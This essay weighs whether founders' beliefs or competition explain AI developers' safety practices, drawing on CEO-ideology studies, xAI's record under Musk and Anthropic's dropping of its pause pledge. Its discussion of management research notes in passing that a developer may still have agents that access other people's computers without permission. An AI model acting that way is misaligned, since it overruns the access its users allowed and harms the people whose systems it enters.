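Most incautious acts are consistent with several motives, so they reveal little about which one is at work. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a founder acts from belief and an 80 per cent chance that he acts for profit. His company then skips an expensive test, which a believer would do 90 per cent of the time and a profit-seeker 80 per cent. The chance that he acts from belief rises only to 22 per cent. Suppose instead that he turns down a $50 million contract because the customer insists on a $1 million safety audit. If a believer would do that 30 per cent of the time and a profit-seeker 3 per cent,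 the chance rises from 20 to 71 per cent.

Conviction is easiest to recognise when acting on it hurts the company. It should also survive a change in incentives, so a founder who really thinks safety tests are harmful would keep refusing them even if insurers began offering discounts to companies that ran them. People inside the company would also use the doctrine to win arguments. If a manager told staff to skip a virology test because delay kills patients, that would be good evidence of accelerationism, whereas skipping it because Google was launching on Tuesday would be evidence of competition.

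No such message from a frontier developer seems to be public. The closest is the former xAI employee's claim that Elon Musk equates safety with censorship, which is a different doctrine.

### Research on leaders' beliefs

Management researchers have studied a broader version of this question for decades. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds "partially" predict what their organisations do. *Upper Echelons Theory*, a later chapter, attributes this to executives seeing situations through "their own highly personalized lenses". Given the same unclear test result, one chief executive might see a reason to delay while another might see a false alarm.

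Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, tested the idea on 249 chief executives. They measured each executive's politics from donations to the two main American parties in the ten years before taking the job. They then looked at corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary action to benefit people other than the owners, such as cutting pollution more than the law requires. Companies made greater advances in social responsibility under liberal chief executives than under conservative ones, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. The companies' political action committees also tended to give in line with the chief executive's politics.

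Chin and colleagues found that liberal chief executives kept up their programmes when profits were poor, while conservatives tended to cut back. They call the conservatives "fair weather supporters" in a passage reprinted in Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013). This tests whether a belief survives a change in incentives. The test could work in reverse for accelerationists, and a founder's belief would fail it if the founder neglected safety only while doing so was profitable.

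The donations were made before the appointment, so the job is unlikely to have created the politics. But a board that already wanted to spend more on good causes might have picked a liberal to do it. Party donations are also a poor measure of views on AI, because e/acc followers split about evenly between left and right in the movement's own informal poll.

It is harder to settle how much a chief executive matters. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, attribute about 30 per cent of the variance in companies' social responsibility scores to chief executives. If all those differences disappeared, the standard deviation of the scores would fall by only about 16 per cent. The 30 per cent also includes everything about a chief executive, from politics to energy. They found that chief executives had a smaller effect on irresponsible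 conduct than on responsible conduct, and neglecting a safety test is arguably closer to irresponsible conduct.

Their method also gives chief executives more credit than older methods do. Suppose a company scores 5 under one chief executive, 10 under the next and 12 under a third. An older method compares the second one's score with the company's average of 9 and credits her with 1 point. The newer method compares her score with her predecessor's and credits her with 5. That is fairer if she caused the improvement, but the company might have been improving anyway.

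Later studies mostly agree about the direction of the political effect. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covers 751 American chief executives and links liberalism to more responsibility and less irresponsibility. Ozgen, Sim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they combined 420 studies in *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*. They also found that companies that do more good tend to do somewhat more harm. A developer that publishes a long system card may therefore still have agents that access other people's computers without permission.

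The evidence that managers have a personal style is weaker. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed managers from one company to another and concluded that individuals affected investment, finance and organisation. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the exercise and got weaker results. They then randomly shuffled the periods that managers had spent at companies, which should have erased any personal style, but the results were generally about as strong. That makes the 30 per cent figure look less reliable, since it also comes from sorting outcomes by manager. It is less of a problem for Chin and colleagues, who measured the belief separately and in advance.

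Employees also influence what companies do. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, found that employees' political donations predict a company's advances in social responsibility, especially where the business depends on skilled people. AI developers depend on such people more than almost any other business, and OpenAI's staff have already helped stop Greg Brockman's second donation to a super PAC.

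### Musk's warnings and xAI's conduct

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most people in the industry. In 2014 he compared building it to "summoning the demon". He signed the pause letter of March 2023, although he had registered xAI about two weeks before it came out. When he announced xAI that July, he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

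Musk sounded more fatalistic at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. He thought AI would probably turn out well, and said that if it didn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. By the spring of 2026 he was warning about AI again, in his lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that he told the jury AI could kill everyone, and that the judge cut him off and told him not to mention extinction again.

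Musk wanted a pause in 2023, perhaps partly because his new company needed time to catch up. But in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California safety bill that a16z fought, even though it would have covered xAI's own large models. Profit is a weaker explanation for that support, although the bill would have burdened his rivals too. His fear of AI is probably sincere, which makes xAI's thin safety staffing and late system card harder to explain.

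Lack of money is a poor explanation for why xAI didn't hire more safety specialists. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company was burning about $1 billion a month. Thirty specialists at $1 million a year each would have cost 0.25% of its annual spending at that rate. Good specialists are scarce, but OpenAI and other rivals had hired dozens.

Competition explains more. xAI started eight years after OpenAI and had to catch up. At the trial, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Distilling a model means training another model to imitate its output. A company in such a hurry has a reason to skimp on testing, whatever its founder fears. Musk's fear is also compatible with racing. He said a pause was unrealistic, and if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, he may prefer to build it himself.

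Musk's dislike of content restrictions explains another part of xAI's record. Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* notes that he has praised Grok for being "based", slang for speaking without filters. He has also argued that an AI trained to be politically correct learns to lie, and that a truthful one would be safest. On that view, fewer refusals make an AI safer. But xAI should then have been strictest about dishonesty, and it broke its own limit on dishonesty about a week after setting it.

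Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on any view about AI. He told Axios that in every business, Musk questions all assumptions and pushes past guardrails that other people won't touch. At Tesla, Musk wanted buying a car to take as few clicks as ordering a pizza, and he got his way. McNeill was promoting a book about Musk's methods, so he had a reason to see them in everything Musk does. Still, Musk defended xAI's lack of a safety department by pointing to Tesla and SpaceX, which suggests he runs the companies alike.

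Competition and this habit of management explain xAI's conduct better than accelerationism does. Musk could spend more on precautions, and his stated belief would justify doing so, but it has restrained xAI very little.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's leaders also warn of catastrophe, and in February 2026 they gave up their firmest promise. Since September 2023, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise also covered deployment.

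Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, stronger models are available.
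- Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so the government action it had hoped for had not come.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

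These reasons are connected by competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that also gives "heightened competition" as a reason. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

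A careful developer can raise the overall risk of catastrophe by pausing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are racing, and whoever finishes first determines the outcome. The careful one would cause a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time if it won, and the careless one 5 per cent. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 3 per cent. If the careful developer pauses, its own risk falls to 0.2 per cent, but its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, and the overall risk rises to about 4.5 per cent.

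If the rival is just as careful, though, the same pause lowers the overall risk from 1 per cent to 0.92 per cent. The argument depends on the rival being less careful, and every company can easily believe that about its rivals. Anthropic also earns more by continuing, so the argument suits its interests as well as its stated beliefs.

The company admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It dropped its pledge before competition forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, which could be either sensible planning or convenience. In the company's favour, it accepted the bad publicity of dropping the pledge when it could have kept it and defined the later safeguards so loosely that any model would pass. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

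Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. It would lose relatively little by delaying in either case, which makes it something of a fair-weather supporter of pausing by the standard of Chin and colleagues.

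thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI developer worthless. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and by late May Anthropic had revised it three more times. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw before it has to keep it.

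"Worthless" goes too far, because Anthropic has given up business and time for caution. Axios reports that it lost a Pentagon contract over a disagreement about safety measures, after which xAI and OpenAI stepped in. In November it delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. Caution is part of what Anthropic sells, so neither decision was purely a sacrifice, but a company with no conviction would probably have kept the contract. Anthropic's beliefs seem strong enough to affect particular decisions, but not to sustain an open-ended promise to stop while others continue.

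### Whether the doctrine is a cover

Many critics think it is a mistake to focus on what accelerationists believe. Molly White argues in Citation Needed that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both put a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. She writes that either can justify almost anything a follower already wants to do, and that both suit people who are getting rich. She asks which billionaires have adopted one of these philosophies and then decided that their own fortunes were indefensible.

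Mother Jones similarly complains that e/acc prescribes no actions and offers no way to measure a better world. It quotes Marc Andreessen's claim that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic". That belief is convenient for an investor because it makes his ordinary work count as charity.

White is right to ask whether anyone has given something up for the belief, and it is hard to name a declared accelerationist who clearly has. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to a super PAC, but they could expect lighter regulation to help their investments. Despite its accelerationist doctrine, their firm, a16z, also bought a stake in Safe Superintelligence, a profitable-looking company that puts safety first.

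Critics who say e/acc can justify anything can't also blame it for reckless conduct, because a belief that justifies every choice can't explain why a company made one and not another. In practice, e/acc does rule out a few choices, such as asking for a pause, so it may have a small influence on what companies do.

Self-interest also doesn't prove insincerity. A dentist earns money from fillings and may still be right that a tooth needs one. The Stanford students who disliked business regulation before they had companies to protect are some evidence that the attitude can come before the financial interest. If profiting from a belief discredited it, Anthropic's warnings would be discredited too, because a company that sells careful AI gains when customers worry about careless AI.

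Private papers from the OpenAI trial show how belief and incentive can mix. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to his co-founders that their duty should be to humanity. Within weeks he asked in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Yet in the same diary he called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. Musk's lawyers chose the passages to embarrass Brockman, but even their selection includes this moral objection. The jury did not rule on anyone's motives, because it found in under two hours that Musk had sued too late.

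Financial interest can also produce sincere belief. People more easily accept an argument that permits what they already planned to do, and after a few years they may believe it without any thought of money. If founders come to reject caution this way, arguing with them will change little while the rewards stay the same. Making them pay for accidents would probably do more, though they might keep the belief even after the rewards that produced it are gone.

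### Comparisons that remain confounded

The companies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of belief. xAI and Mistral, both founded in 2023, publish less testing than OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, so a company's age predicts its published testing about as well as its leader's opinions do. Mistral's open weights fit Arthur Mensch's opinions, but giving models away also makes sense for a smaller company trying to win customers from richer rivals. The lack of danger tests in Nous Research's Hermes 4 report fits the company's dislike of refusals, but its small size and weaker models could also explain it.

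It is also hard to tell how investors affect the companies they fund. If companies that a16z funds turned out to be less cautious than others, the firm might have made them so, or it might have picked founders who already agreed with it.

Watching one company while its incentives change avoids some of these problems. Precise promises became riskier on 1 January 2026, when California's law began requiring the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks later, and by the end of June xAI had removed the numerical thresholds from its framework. The two companies' leaders talk very differently about safety, but both companies removed precise commitments after the law took effect.

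Even here the causes overlap. Anthropic says it meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the law may have had little influence on its decision. Competition and the political climate were also changing for both companies in the same months.
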